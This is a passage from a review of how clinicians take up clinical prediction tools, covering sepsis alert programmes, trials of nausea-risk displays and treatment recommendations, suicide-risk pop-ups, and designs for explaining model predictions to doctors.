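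Several physicians wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had caught. Some physicians also wanted to know the reasons for the model's results, and asked the nurses why a patient who did not look septic had a red card. The nurses could not tell them. Instead, they described what they had found in the chart, such as a cough or a test the physician had already ordered, to show that they had looked into the case. This gave the physician clinical reasons to consider sepsis, but they were the nurse's reasons and might have had little to do with the model's.

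Physicians who distrusted a result still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner, so they relied on the model a little. In the Vienna experiment, by contrast, explanations were associated with higher stated trust but no greater reliance. The Duke study has no figures on how often physicians agreed with the nurses. Four of its 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme, which could have made the answers more favourable.

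### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, had the best response of the three. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the system at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised alerts on 31,591 of them. Providers entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% they did so within three hours. In earlier studies of decision support, clinicians typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts. Providers confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

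TREWS gave clinicians much more than a risk probability. An alert appeared as an icon in the clinician's patient list, without a pop-up or a page. Clicking it opened a screen with the probabilities of sepsis and death, the factors behind the alert and the status of the patient's sepsis treatment. The provider could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived, and could order treatment from the same screen. Nurses could check an alert first and pass it on to a provider.

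The 89% measures whether providers answered the alerts and is weak evidence of whether they agreed with them or found them useful. A Philadelphia doctor who called an alert worthless after examining the patient would still have counted toward the 89% by recording the result. Only about half of the alerts that providers confirmed (5,388 of 10,644) concerned patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis. Providers also failed to confirm 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did have sepsis by that definition.

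Among patients with sepsis, those whose provider confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the rest, after adjustment for differences between patients. Doctors probably confirm the clearest cases fastest and would have treated those patients sooner anyway. Adjustment can remove only part of this bias. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, raises the same concern about a related finding that prompt confirmation was associated with a 3.3 percentage point lower mortality rate.

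*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. These clinicians did not see understanding the model's calculations as a main reason for using it. Most could not say how it differed from a simple rule, and some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits. They did not think knowing its logic for a particular patient would change their decisions. One physician said that knowing it was a machine-learning tool that "does data mining" would be "more than enough".

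The clinicians' trust came from watching the system handle different kinds of patients, from colleagues' recommendations and from published tests of its accuracy. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the physician's own. The clinicians could also question the developers and ask for changes to the screen or the sensitivity of the alerts.

Reasons may still matter. The TREWS screen listed the measurements the model had used, with a star beside the most important. Busy clinicians seldom explored this information, but they knew it was there and never had to work without it. The alerts were also easy to check because the developers, after feedback from clinicians, had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Doctors could therefore usually see for themselves that something was wrong with the patient. TREWS had also replaced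 an irritating alert that kept firing for patients after a provider had ruled out sepsis, so most replacements would have seemed better.

The researchers also had a financial interest in the system's success. One researcher on the interview study is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which licenses technology from Johns Hopkins. Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria (who founded the company) and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue.

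### False alarms and the Epic Sepsis Model

Alert fatigue caused by too many false alarms is a serious alternative to opacity as an explanation for poor acceptance. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health professionals' views, found complaints about alert fatigue, opacity, complexity and low precision.

The best-documented false alarms come from a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all admissions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its C-statistic was 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is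 lacking in predictive power* reports that this was substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. A model can therefore do well on the vendor's test and still be poor at finding the patients doctors want to treat.

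In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It outperformed the first version in all four, with C-statistics between 0.82 and 0.92. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

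Even after local adjustment, the sepsis model's scores did not mean the same thing at every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A patient with a score of 30 would therefore have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. The score is not a probability, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Because it runs from 0 to 100, a clinician could misread 30 as a 30% chance of sepsis.

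The table compares the accuracy of these models, counting each hospital visit once. The studies defined sepsis differently, so small differences mean little.

| Model and setting | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Early Warning System 2.0, Philadelphia | 26% | 29% |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | 82% | 25% |
| Epic, first version, Michigan | 33% | 12% |
| Epic, second version, four health systems | 60% (set by researchers) | 13–26% |
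| Epic, second version, Tufts Medicine | 62% | 14.5% |

Philadelphia's doctors may have disliked their alerts partly because Early Warning System 2.0 missed about three-quarters of cases. Staff who see a system miss patients may stop taking its warnings seriously, as the Duke physician's complaint suggests. False alarms alone cannot explain the dislike, because about the same share of TREWS alerts were false, and Early Warning System 2.0 produced few alerts.

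Counting each visit once also makes a model look better than it does to the staff who receive its alerts. The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the score of a patient who never develops sepsis can cross the cut-off many times and still count as one false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version on 31,951 visits to the three Tufts hospitals near Boston, while it ran silently and without local adjustment. Counting by visit, they found six false alerts for every true one and a C-statistic of 0.86. When they checked the scores hour by hour against whether the patient developed sepsis within the next eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the C-statistic fell to 0.62.

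If staff need ten minutes to check each alert, they spend 70 minutes to find one true case when there are six false alerts for every true one, and more than four hours when there are 24. That could still be worthwhile. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. By the formula for a decision threshold, the alerts do more good than harm if the benefit of one justified check exceeds the combined harm of 24 needless ones. But the formula holds only if staff check the twenty-fifth alert as carefully as the first, and alert fatigue makes that unlikely.

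Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after one has fired. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but note that it reduces the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the C-statistic dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced the alerts that would have come at the right time.

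The University of Michigan switched off its Epic alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had said the alerts were too frequent and were wearing them out, EHRIntelligence reported. Explaining each alert would have given those nurses more to read. It might have helped them dismiss false alarms faster, but only if checking the explanation took less time than checking the patient.

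### Alerts that come too late or too early

A correct alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. In Michigan's test of the first Epic model, it flagged a patient whom clinicians had missed in only 7% of sepsis cases. Duke's emergency physicians similarly said that they thought about sepsis all the time and expected Sepsis Watch to be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with fewer resources.

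The second Epic model gives clinicians more information they don't already have. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before clinicians had first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the C-statistic fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the health system. Staff would therefore have had time to act on the alerts, but these results don't show whether they would have believed them.

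Developers can avoid telling staff what they already know by sending alerts earlier, but a patient who is hours away from sepsis may look well. A Duke nurse said emergency physicians often declined to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the alerts were meant to get patients treated before they became unstable. Some nurses also had doubts and waited for more results before calling, which used up some of the time gained by the early alert. At Johns Hopkins, providers were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis if the patient lacked the usual symptoms.

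Providers at Johns Hopkins could see the factors behind each alert but still tended to dismiss the less obvious cases. Reasons might be expected to matter most for these early alerts, because the patient doesn't yet look ill. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to treat a patient without apparent symptoms, clinicians mentioned evidence from a clinical trial, or seeing for themselves that patients whose alerts they had dismissed later developed sepsis. Having TREWS alert only after organ dysfunction appeared avoided much of the problem, but the warnings came later.

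### The work an alert creates

Alerts also take up staff time. AHRQ PSNet's *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* summarises interviews with nurses at a hospital that had used such a system for a year. The nurses raised six themes, including workflow interruptions, inaccuracy, whether they could act on the alerts, and having to put other work aside. They also felt the programme undervalued core nursing skills. The summary does not list a lack of reasons for the alerts among the themes.

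TREWS was designed to interrupt as little as possible, but workload still affected how staff responded. Providers were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many others in the previous 24 hours. They were more likely to dismiss correct alerts in the evening and at night, perhaps because dismissing an alert was quicker than completing the documentation for sepsis. Providers who had recently evaluated another alert were 22% more likely to answer a new one within three hours. Familiarity with the system may have helped, or people who liked it may have used it more often.

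Hospitals can take some of this work off bedside staff by sending the scores to a dedicated team first. At Duke, nurses on such a team called emergency physicians about patients at risk of sepsis. The physicians said in interviews that they often ignored pop-ups in the health record but listened when a colleague called. The nurses learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid calling at the end of a shift. Physicians still found the calls disruptive, especially when they already knew about the patient. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

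Patient Safety Solutions describes a larger team of 20 critical care nurses who monitored a deterioration score around the clock. At first they called the bedside nurse about every alert, but the hospital later allowed them to skip the false positives. In both programmes, a person worked out whether the bedside staff would learn anything useful from an alert, which the model could not do.

Such teams are expensive, and Henry and colleagues argue that hospitals would struggle to provide one for every condition they want to monitor. They consider accurate, infrequent alerts sent straight to bedside clinicians more practical. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review from July 2026, suggests that the main obstacle may now be fitting predictions into clinical work rather than building better models. It found that studies were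 inconsistent on basic matters such as who should receive an alert and how many alerts staff can manage.

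## Does recommending an action, or changing how the risk is delivered, raise its use?

The sepsis programmes differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the format of the alerts mattered. Two studies with anaesthetists in Utrecht came closer to a fair comparison because both used the same model to predict nausea after surgery. The first study showed only the risk on the screen, and the later one added a recommended treatment.

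Reilly and Evans distinguished these assistive and directive formats in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006). To turn an assistive tool into a directive one, someone has to choose an action and the threshold for taking it. They wanted researchers to estimate the likely effect on patients before making that change, then measure the actual effect in practice. Very few rules had gone through such an impact analysis, and they argued that without one, clinicians cannot know whether a rule does good or harm.

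### A bare risk on the anaesthetist's screen

From March 2006 to December 2007, the Utrecht researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see the model's risk for each patient or to work as usual. The anaesthetists treated 12,032 patients in total. The researchers randomised doctors instead of patients because an anaesthetist who sees many predicted risks may get better at judging patients without them, which would make the two groups harder to compare. The main analysis covered only 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients, mostly because it excluded doctors who had treated fewer than 50 patients.

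The predicted risk stayed on the screen throughout the operation, with no advice about treatment. Anaesthetists could give up to three anti-nausea drugs and could also use propofol instead of an inhaled anaesthetic. The researchers counted propofol as a fourth preventive treatment. Anaesthetists who saw the risks attended teaching sessions on how the model worked and how effective each treatment was, so they knew more about their tool than many users of hospital software do.

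The researchers divided the patients into ten risk groups, and the table shows three of them. The nausea figures cover the 70% of patients with complete follow-up.

| Predicted risk | Anaesthetist saw the risk | No preventive treatment | Two or more treatments | Nausea or vomiting within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | No | 75% | 1% | 18% |
| 6–18% | Yes | 82% | 2% | 20% |
| 37–42% | No | 42% | 6% | 45% |
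| 37–42% | Yes | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| 59–81% | No | 23% | 23% | 69% |
| 59–81% | Yes | 12% | 52% | 68% |

Anaesthetists who saw the predicted risks gave more treatment to high-risk patients and slightly less to low-risk ones. The average patient received about 0.75 treatments instead of 0.66. The regression analysis put the overall increase at a rate ratio of 2.0, but this does not mean that treatment doubled for the average patient, because the effect grew with the patient's risk.

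The extra treatment did not reduce nausea. Among patients whose anaesthetists saw the risk, 41% had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% under usual care. The odds ratio was 0.97, where 1 means no difference. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.87 to 1.10.

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that each treatment would cut a patient's risk of nausea by a quarter. On that assumption, an extra 0.09 treatments per patient should have lowered the overall rate by only about one percentage point, so the overall result is not surprising. The result in the highest-risk group is harder to explain, because those patients received about half a treatment more on average. That should have lowered their rate from 69% to roughly 60%, but it was 68%.

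Kappen and colleagues suggested several reasons. The drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in earlier trials, which often studied selected groups such as women having keyhole surgery. Anaesthetists rarely gave more than two treatments, even to patients at the highest risk. The model may also have been too weak to improve on clinical judgement, since anaesthetists who never saw its predictions already gave high-risk patients more treatment. Because the trial tested the model, the doctors' decisions and the drugs together, the researchers could not separate these explanations.

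The change in prescribing matters more to the argument about acceptance than the lack of benefit, because it shows that anaesthetists took account of a bare percentage without a recommendation or reasons for the individual patient. A risk-only tool can therefore influence doctors, at least when it displays the number throughout the operation and the doctors already know the treatments.

### Adding a recommended treatment

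The group then tried the model again with treatment recommendations added. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares care before and after the change in 1,483 inpatients who had planned surgery. With the recommendations, anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients 0.5 more anti-nausea drugs than before (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.6). This time nausea fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) in high-risk patients. If 43% of patients had nausea before the change, as in the earlier trial's usual-care group, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that to about 31%.

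Kappen and colleagues present the two studies as the first comparison of an assistive and a directive format for one model in one setting, and conclude that the directive format has more effect on both practice and patients. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the second study compared the risk plus advice with usual care, not with the risk alone. The two formats can therefore only be compared across studies done at different times. The patients differed too, because the first trial also included people who went home the same day.

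The researchers also did not randomise anyone in the second study. Of its 42 attending physicians, 34 had been in the earlier trial and had learned from its results how common nausea was in their hospital. Some may have begun to prescribe more for that reason. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that prescribing and nausea both changed most in high-risk patients, as one would expect if the recommendations were responsible. But anaesthetists who had become more concerned about nausea would probably also have focused on the patients most likely to have it.

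The recommendation changed the format and also set a standard, based largely on international guidelines, for how much treatment a patient at a given risk should receive. In the first trial, the hospital's protocol listed drugs, doses and timing but did not specify how many drugs to give at each level of risk. A department could introduce such a standard with a wall chart and a staff meeting. To isolate the effect of the on-screen advice, researchers would have to compare anaesthetists who receive only the standard with others who also see it applied to each patient.

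The benefit also seems too large to be explained by the extra medication alone. High-risk patients in the second study received about half a drug more on average, but so did the highest-risk group in the first, whose nausea rate hardly changed. If 69% of high-risk patients had been nauseous before the change, an odds ratio of 0.45 would mean a fall to 50%, which is a larger drop than an extra half a drug should produce. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.72, would mean a fall to about 62%, which is plausible. The true benefit may therefore be closer to this smaller estimate, or something else in the hospital may have improved at the same time.

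Still, a recommendation probably does make a nausea risk easier to act on. The anaesthetists themselves thought so.

### Why the number was hard to use

At the end of the first trial, the Utrecht group asked the anaesthetists how they made decisions, interviewing eight of them and surveying all 57, of whom 53 replied (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2015, *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*).

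Most of those interviewed did not prioritise nausea, which they saw as a side effect of anaesthesia and less important than serious complications. They also decided on treatment mostly by intuition. One resident described forming an overall view of the patient and added, "I am not actually calculating the risk." Anaesthetists who had seen the predictions said they used them but could not explain how. One had relied on the numbers for a while, then gradually stopped using them without knowing why.

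The prescribing data support this account. At the start of the trial, the typical anaesthetist reported a threshold of 30% for giving preventive treatment. Yet two in five patients with a displayed risk of 37% to 42% received none. Some anaesthetists had thresholds of 50% or higher, which explains part of the gap, but about one in five patients with a displayed risk of 52% to 59% also went untreated. Many anaesthetists evidently did not compare the displayed risk with the threshold they had reported.

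Another complaint was that the model predicted nausea without weighing the benefits and risks of the drugs. Dexamethasone, for example, can be a poor choice for a patient with diabetes or a weakened immune system. An anaesthetist who saw "77%" still had to work out whether the patient could safely take the drug, which was a lot of effort for a problem that few considered urgent.

Anaesthetists who had seen the tool's risk estimates expected to follow a recommendation if it gave one. Those in the usual-care group mostly thought a recommendation would add little, and the survey found the same difference in preference. Perhaps doctors discover how hard a percentage is to use only after they have tried. But the researchers thought of this comparison after the interviews, and the survey questions on attitudes to prediction models were not very consistent with one another, so the evidence for the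 barriers comes mainly from eight people.

How keen anaesthetists said they were on preventing nausea in the survey also had no association with how many anti-nausea drugs they gave during the trial or how many of their patients felt sick. The researchers had expected the keener ones to prescribe more.

Kappen and colleagues considered a recommendation an important step, but they also advised hospitals to show the reasoning and research behind a predicted risk. One senior anaesthetist had told them that "you need to know which factors contributed to that particular risk" before treating it. The researchers said they could not tell whether such information would improve decisions or whether the wish for it was a sign of overconfidence.

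### Survival estimates for seriously ill patients

Doctors might pay more attention to a prediction about death than to one about nausea. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results of SUPPORT, a study at five US teaching hospitals. The patients had life-threatening illnesses, and almost half died within six months.

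The researchers first spent two years observing 4,301 patients. Only 47% of physicians knew when their patients did not want resuscitation. Among patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

In the second phase, which covered 4,804 patients, the researchers randomly assigned groups of physicians, by specialty, to usual care or to a programme of support. Physicians in the programme received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving to each day of the next six months, and predictions about resuscitation and later disability. A specially trained nurse met patients, families and staff several times to find out what the patients wanted, encourage pain control and help with planning.

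The programme did not improve care. Forty per cent of its patients discussed resuscitation with their physician, compared with 37% of the others. Physicians in the programme wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier, and their patients spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. These physicians may have known their patients' wishes slightly better (adjusted ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.49), but reported pain may also have been higher (1.15, 1.00 to 1.33).

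SUPPORT is good evidence that accurate-looking probabilities are not enough to change entrenched habits, but weaker evidence that adding recommendations would help. A computer cannot sensibly recommend a do-not-resuscitate order from a survival estimate, because the decision depends on what the patient wants. It could recommend a conversation about those wishes, but in SUPPORT a nurse was already encouraging physicians to have one. The nurses who relayed sepsis scores at Duke were asking for something much easier, since a physician can order a blood test in seconds. Connors and colleagues concluded that better care for dying patients might need "more proactive and forceful measures".

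### A pop-up or an icon

Some software interrupts the clinician. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested the effect of these interruptions at neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Patients with some neurological diseases, such as Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient.

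When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly chose one of two ways to tell the clinician. In one, an alert popped up and an icon appeared in the panel that summarised the patient's record. In the other, a notice reading "elevated suicide risk score" appeared only in the panel. A clinician who moved the cursor over the notice saw the same pop-up and could respond in the same way. Both versions used the same model, gave the same information and suggested the same action, an in-person assessment of suicide risk.

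Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the notice alone (4%). The rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up; the 18-fold difference that Walsh and colleagues describe is an odds ratio. No comparison of formats in Utrecht or at the sepsis programmes produced a gap this large, and none of the gap was due to better reasons or advice.

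Clinicians documented an assessment for only 63 of the 121 patients they said they would assess after a pop-up. That is 22% of all visits with the pop-up, compared with 4% with the notice alone. A year earlier, before either version existed, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of comparable visits. The passive notice therefore brought no visible improvement over having no tool, presumably because hardly anyone looked at it. Counting only clicks would have shown a gap of 38 percentage points between the two versions, about twice the 18-point gap in documented assessments.

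The trial was too small to show whether the extra screening prevented harm. The researchers found no suicide attempts in either group in the 30 days after the visits. The patients' predicted risks averaged a little over 3%, so about 19 of the 561 patients would have been expected to attempt suicide if the model had been well calibrated. Some attempts may never have reached the hospital's records, but the model probably overestimated the risk, which would mean the pop-up got clinicians to act on numbers that were too high.

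In this case a needless alert was a small burden, because it led to a few questions, and only 8% of visits triggered one. If every department added its own pop-up, clinicians would soon learn to dismiss them. Walsh and colleagues cite research in which clinicians preferred passive displays even though they knew they might overlook them. A hospital therefore has to save interruptions for risks that clinicians would otherwise miss and can act on.

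### The costs of telling clinicians what to do

Several Utrecht anaesthetists were uneasy about a directive tool taking over part of their judgement. One had no objection to a recommendation "as long as it does not become compulsory". Another said that doctors, who bear the responsibility, feel they can decide for themselves. Their concern was partly about status, but also practical, because the model left out expected opioid use, which raises the risk of nausea, and the illnesses that make particular drugs dangerous. An anaesthetist who treats the recommendation as an order may ignore both. The experienced nurses in Brisbane had the same worry about colleagues who reacted to a score and stopped thinking about the patient.

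Clinicians may also follow a recommendation when it is wrong. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which clinicians and a second group decided whether to call the police to an emergency. When a biased model told them to call, both groups tended to comply. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased. Flags from an unbiased model still raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by more than half (odds ratio 1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.38).

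That is close to appropriate reliance, since clinicians used the good flags without being misled by the bad ones. It suggests that people can correct a faulty model more easily when it describes the risk than when it tells them what to do. But the researchers were not certain why clinicians treated the two models differently, and noted that the biased one recommended calling the police more often. The task also had little in common with prescribing a drug. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a directive format by how often staff follow it.

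A recommendation also needs evidence that the recommended action works. The Utrecht group's first study found no benefit, even though randomised trials had already shown that the drugs prevent nausea. Many tools recommend actions with far less support. For instance, an early warning system that tells staff to give antibiotics to every patient above a certain score depends on the assumption that antibiotics help the patients the model selects, including those no doctor would have suspected of having an infection.

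Even an effective treatment is not worth giving at every level of risk. A drug that cuts the risk of nausea by a quarter will spare about 19 of every 100 patients whose risk is 77%, but only 3 of every 100 whose risk is 12%, and it exposes all 100 to its side effects in both cases. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations* argues that a hospital hoping to eliminate nausea would have to set lower risk thresholds for treatment and accept more liberal use of the drugs. Choosing a threshold means judging how much extra medication a small reduction in nausea justifies, and clinicians may not notice this judgement once the threshold is built into the software.

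Kappen and colleagues suggest that hospitals estimate a tool's effect before installing it, by combining the model's accuracy, the treatment's effectiveness and a realistic guess at how often doctors will follow the advice. This takes little effort and can show that a tool has no chance of helping. It can also help hospitals choose the threshold.

They do not think every tool needs a recommendation. Where clinicians already reason in probabilities, a new number may take little extra effort to use. This may have been true of the emergency physicians in California who wanted a heart-failure risk to help them decide on admission, although the tool they eventually tried also gave treatment advice. In an operating theatre, where the anaesthetist is busy and nausea is a minor concern, using a percentage alone takes more thought than most people will give it.

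## How can a tool show its reasons in a form clinicians can use?

When a tool recommends a treatment, the anaesthetist does not have to work out how to respond to a 77% risk of nausea, but the recommendation does not show how the tool arrived at that figure. Designers have tried several ways of showing this, and the table applies five of them to the patient from Utrecht.

| Design | What the anaesthetist might see |
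|---|---|
| Ranked contributions | A bar for each input, longest first: earlier nausea, abdominal surgery, female sex, inhaled anaesthetic, age |
| Counterfactual | "With propofol instead of an inhaled anaesthetic, the predicted risk would be 71%" |
| Rule with an intervention | "Earlier nausea and abdominal surgery: high risk. Give preventive drugs" |
| Points score | "4 of 4 risk factors: high risk" |
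| Written summary | "Her risk is high mainly because she has felt sick after surgery before and is having an abdominal operation" |

A graph of the risk over time is another option, but only for patients whose measurements keep changing.

Researchers have rarely tested these designs with the clinicians who would use them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 studies of AI explanations in cardiology. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. Tests with clinicians are mostly small and usually measure which design they prefer, which is a poor guide to how they will make decisions.

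### Ranked contributions

Designers usually draw SHAP contributions as a bar chart with the largest at the top. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) developed such a chart for a model that predicted deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The model used 146 inputs, many of them different summaries of the same measurement. The researchers drew five versions of the display and discussed them with 21 nurses and doctors in three focus groups.

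Participants wanted the risk shown as a percentage rather than as odds, and one bar for each measurement, such as blood pressure, rather than a separate bar for each summary statistic. They asked for plainer wording than "Cr change from min > 0.35", a label meaning that creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had risen more than 0.35 above its lowest value. They found it helpful to see the current value, the lowest value and the size of the rise in a table.

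The clinicians also needed information that a list of each factor's contribution to the prediction doesn't include. A predicted risk of 40% worried them more if they knew that the average risk in the unit was 2%. A low score on a coma scale raises a child's predicted risk of death, but the score means little if the child is sedated. Nurses tended to prefer a simple, fixed display that pointed to an action they could take, while physicians wanted to explore the data.

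The final layout puts the predicted risk and the average risk at the top, with the bar chart below. Clicking a bar shows the values behind it and a graph of that measurement, with the points the model used highlighted. Barda and colleagues did not test this version in the study. They also left out the patient's treatments, assuming the record system would show them elsewhere. That choice is questionable, because a doctor who has to open another page to learn about the sedation may never discount the coma score. *Clinical Needs Assessment of a Machine Learning–Based Asthma Management Tool* describes a tool that instead summarises all the asthma-related information in the record on one screen, along with the patient's one-year risk.

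Even a tidy bar chart can be hard to read if the units are unfamiliar. Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood tests to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Seven of the 15 were unsure what the SHAP values on the chart meant. A short explanation cleared this up, and most then found the chart intuitive. Several wanted the normal range for each blood test.

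Normal ranges are easy to add but can cause new confusion, because SHAP usually compares a patient with the average patient in the data, not with a healthy person. In a group of people with heart failure, the average level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, is far above normal. A patient with twice the normal limit may still be below that average, so the chart could show an abnormal result as lowering the risk. A cardiologist would reasonably take this for a mistake unless the chart also showed the average.

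### Counterfactuals, and how the formats compare

Software produces a counterfactual by searching for small changes to the patient's data that would move the prediction across a cut-off. Haas and colleagues showed participants a table of three altered versions of the same patient. Some participants liked seeing which changes would lower the risk, and a few thought the table would be good for teaching.

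The table was also easy to misread. Six participants took its three rows for successive measurements of one patient, and seven found it slow to read or too dense. Some of the changes made no medical sense. One cardiologist described a sodium level of 155 as "incompatible with life". The cardiologist also worried that a colleague might see a lower risk beside a higher haemoglobin level and order a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Designers can prevent the worst of these problems by letting the software alter only inputs that a clinician controls, and only within a realistic range. Even then, neither a counterfactual nor a feature contribution shows what would happen to the patient if a clinician changed an input.

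The participants also saw a short rule in which two blood results were enough to put the risk between 67% and 100%. Ten thought the rule was too simple or told them nothing new. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. Eight wanted a combination, typically with the chart displayed and the counterfactuals a click away.

Haas and colleagues describe two smaller studies with similar results. In one, ten clinicians reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases and rated three kinds of explanation for a prediction of hospital admission. They preferred SHAP because it seemed simple. In the other, 11 clinicians found SHAP the easiest to interpret, while counterfactuals gave more insight but took more effort. However, counterfactuals did best among the 118 non-experts in an earlier comparison, so the ranking may depend on the audience or on how well each display was drawn.

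The preference for SHAP is plausible, but it is not strong evidence that hospitals should use it. Haas and colleagues showed each participant one patient and one prediction, after a brief introduction to each format. One of the two interviewers had helped to develop the prototype. A chart that confirms what a cardiologist already believes about NT-proBNP will seem clear. No participant had to use a chart to recognise a wrong prediction.

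### Risk and reasons over time

One of the German cardiologists said that an 83% probability alone meant little, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. A line graph of past predictions can show such a rise but not which measurements caused it. To show that, designers can add a heatmap with a row for each measurement, a column for each hour, and a colour in each cell for how far that measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could then see, for example, that breathing rate started to raise the predicted risk at four in the morning and oxygen level two hours later.

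In complex models, the contribution of one measurement depends on the others, so a heatmap's cell for pulse may change colour between two hours even though the pulse was the same in both. The doctor therefore needs the actual measurements as well as the colours.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate display, called AICare, in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. It plots the predicted risk at each of a patient's visits, together with the measurements that influenced it most. A larger marker means a measurement mattered more at that visit. A ranked list of risk factors appears beside the graph, and clicking one adds its history to the graph. AICare also provides a written summary and a comparison with other patients.

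Sixteen staff and trainees in China each assessed ten real patients, five with AICare and five with an ordinary table of the same data and no prediction. Those in kidney medicine judged whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and those in obstetrics judged whether women expecting more than one baby would give birth early. With AICare, average workload on a 100-point questionnaire fell from 47 to 42 and confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, both statistically significant changes. Participants rated the risk graph the most useful feature, although several complained that it became cluttered when they added more measurements.

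Higher confidence is desirable only if decisions improve too, and the study could not show that they did. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy among eight participants at one hospital rose from 62.5% to 72.5% with AICare, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619). The five senior participants got 14 of 25 patients right without AICare and 20 of 25 with it, while the three junior ones got 11 of 15 right without it and 9 of 15 with it. The groups are too small to prove either benefit or harm, but screen recordings suggest a reason to watch for a difference between them. Junior clinicians did less checking than senior ones, who inspected points on the graph about three and a half times as often.

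The comparison also cannot show which part of AICare reduced the workload, because participants who used it had a prediction, a graph, a ranked list and a written summary all at once.

### Rules that come with an intervention

Gang Luo, whose group argued that clinicians need reasons in order to choose preventive care, has developed a method that pairs each reason with something to do about it. Luo, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, applied it to patients of Intermountain Healthcare, a large health system in Utah. It works as follows:

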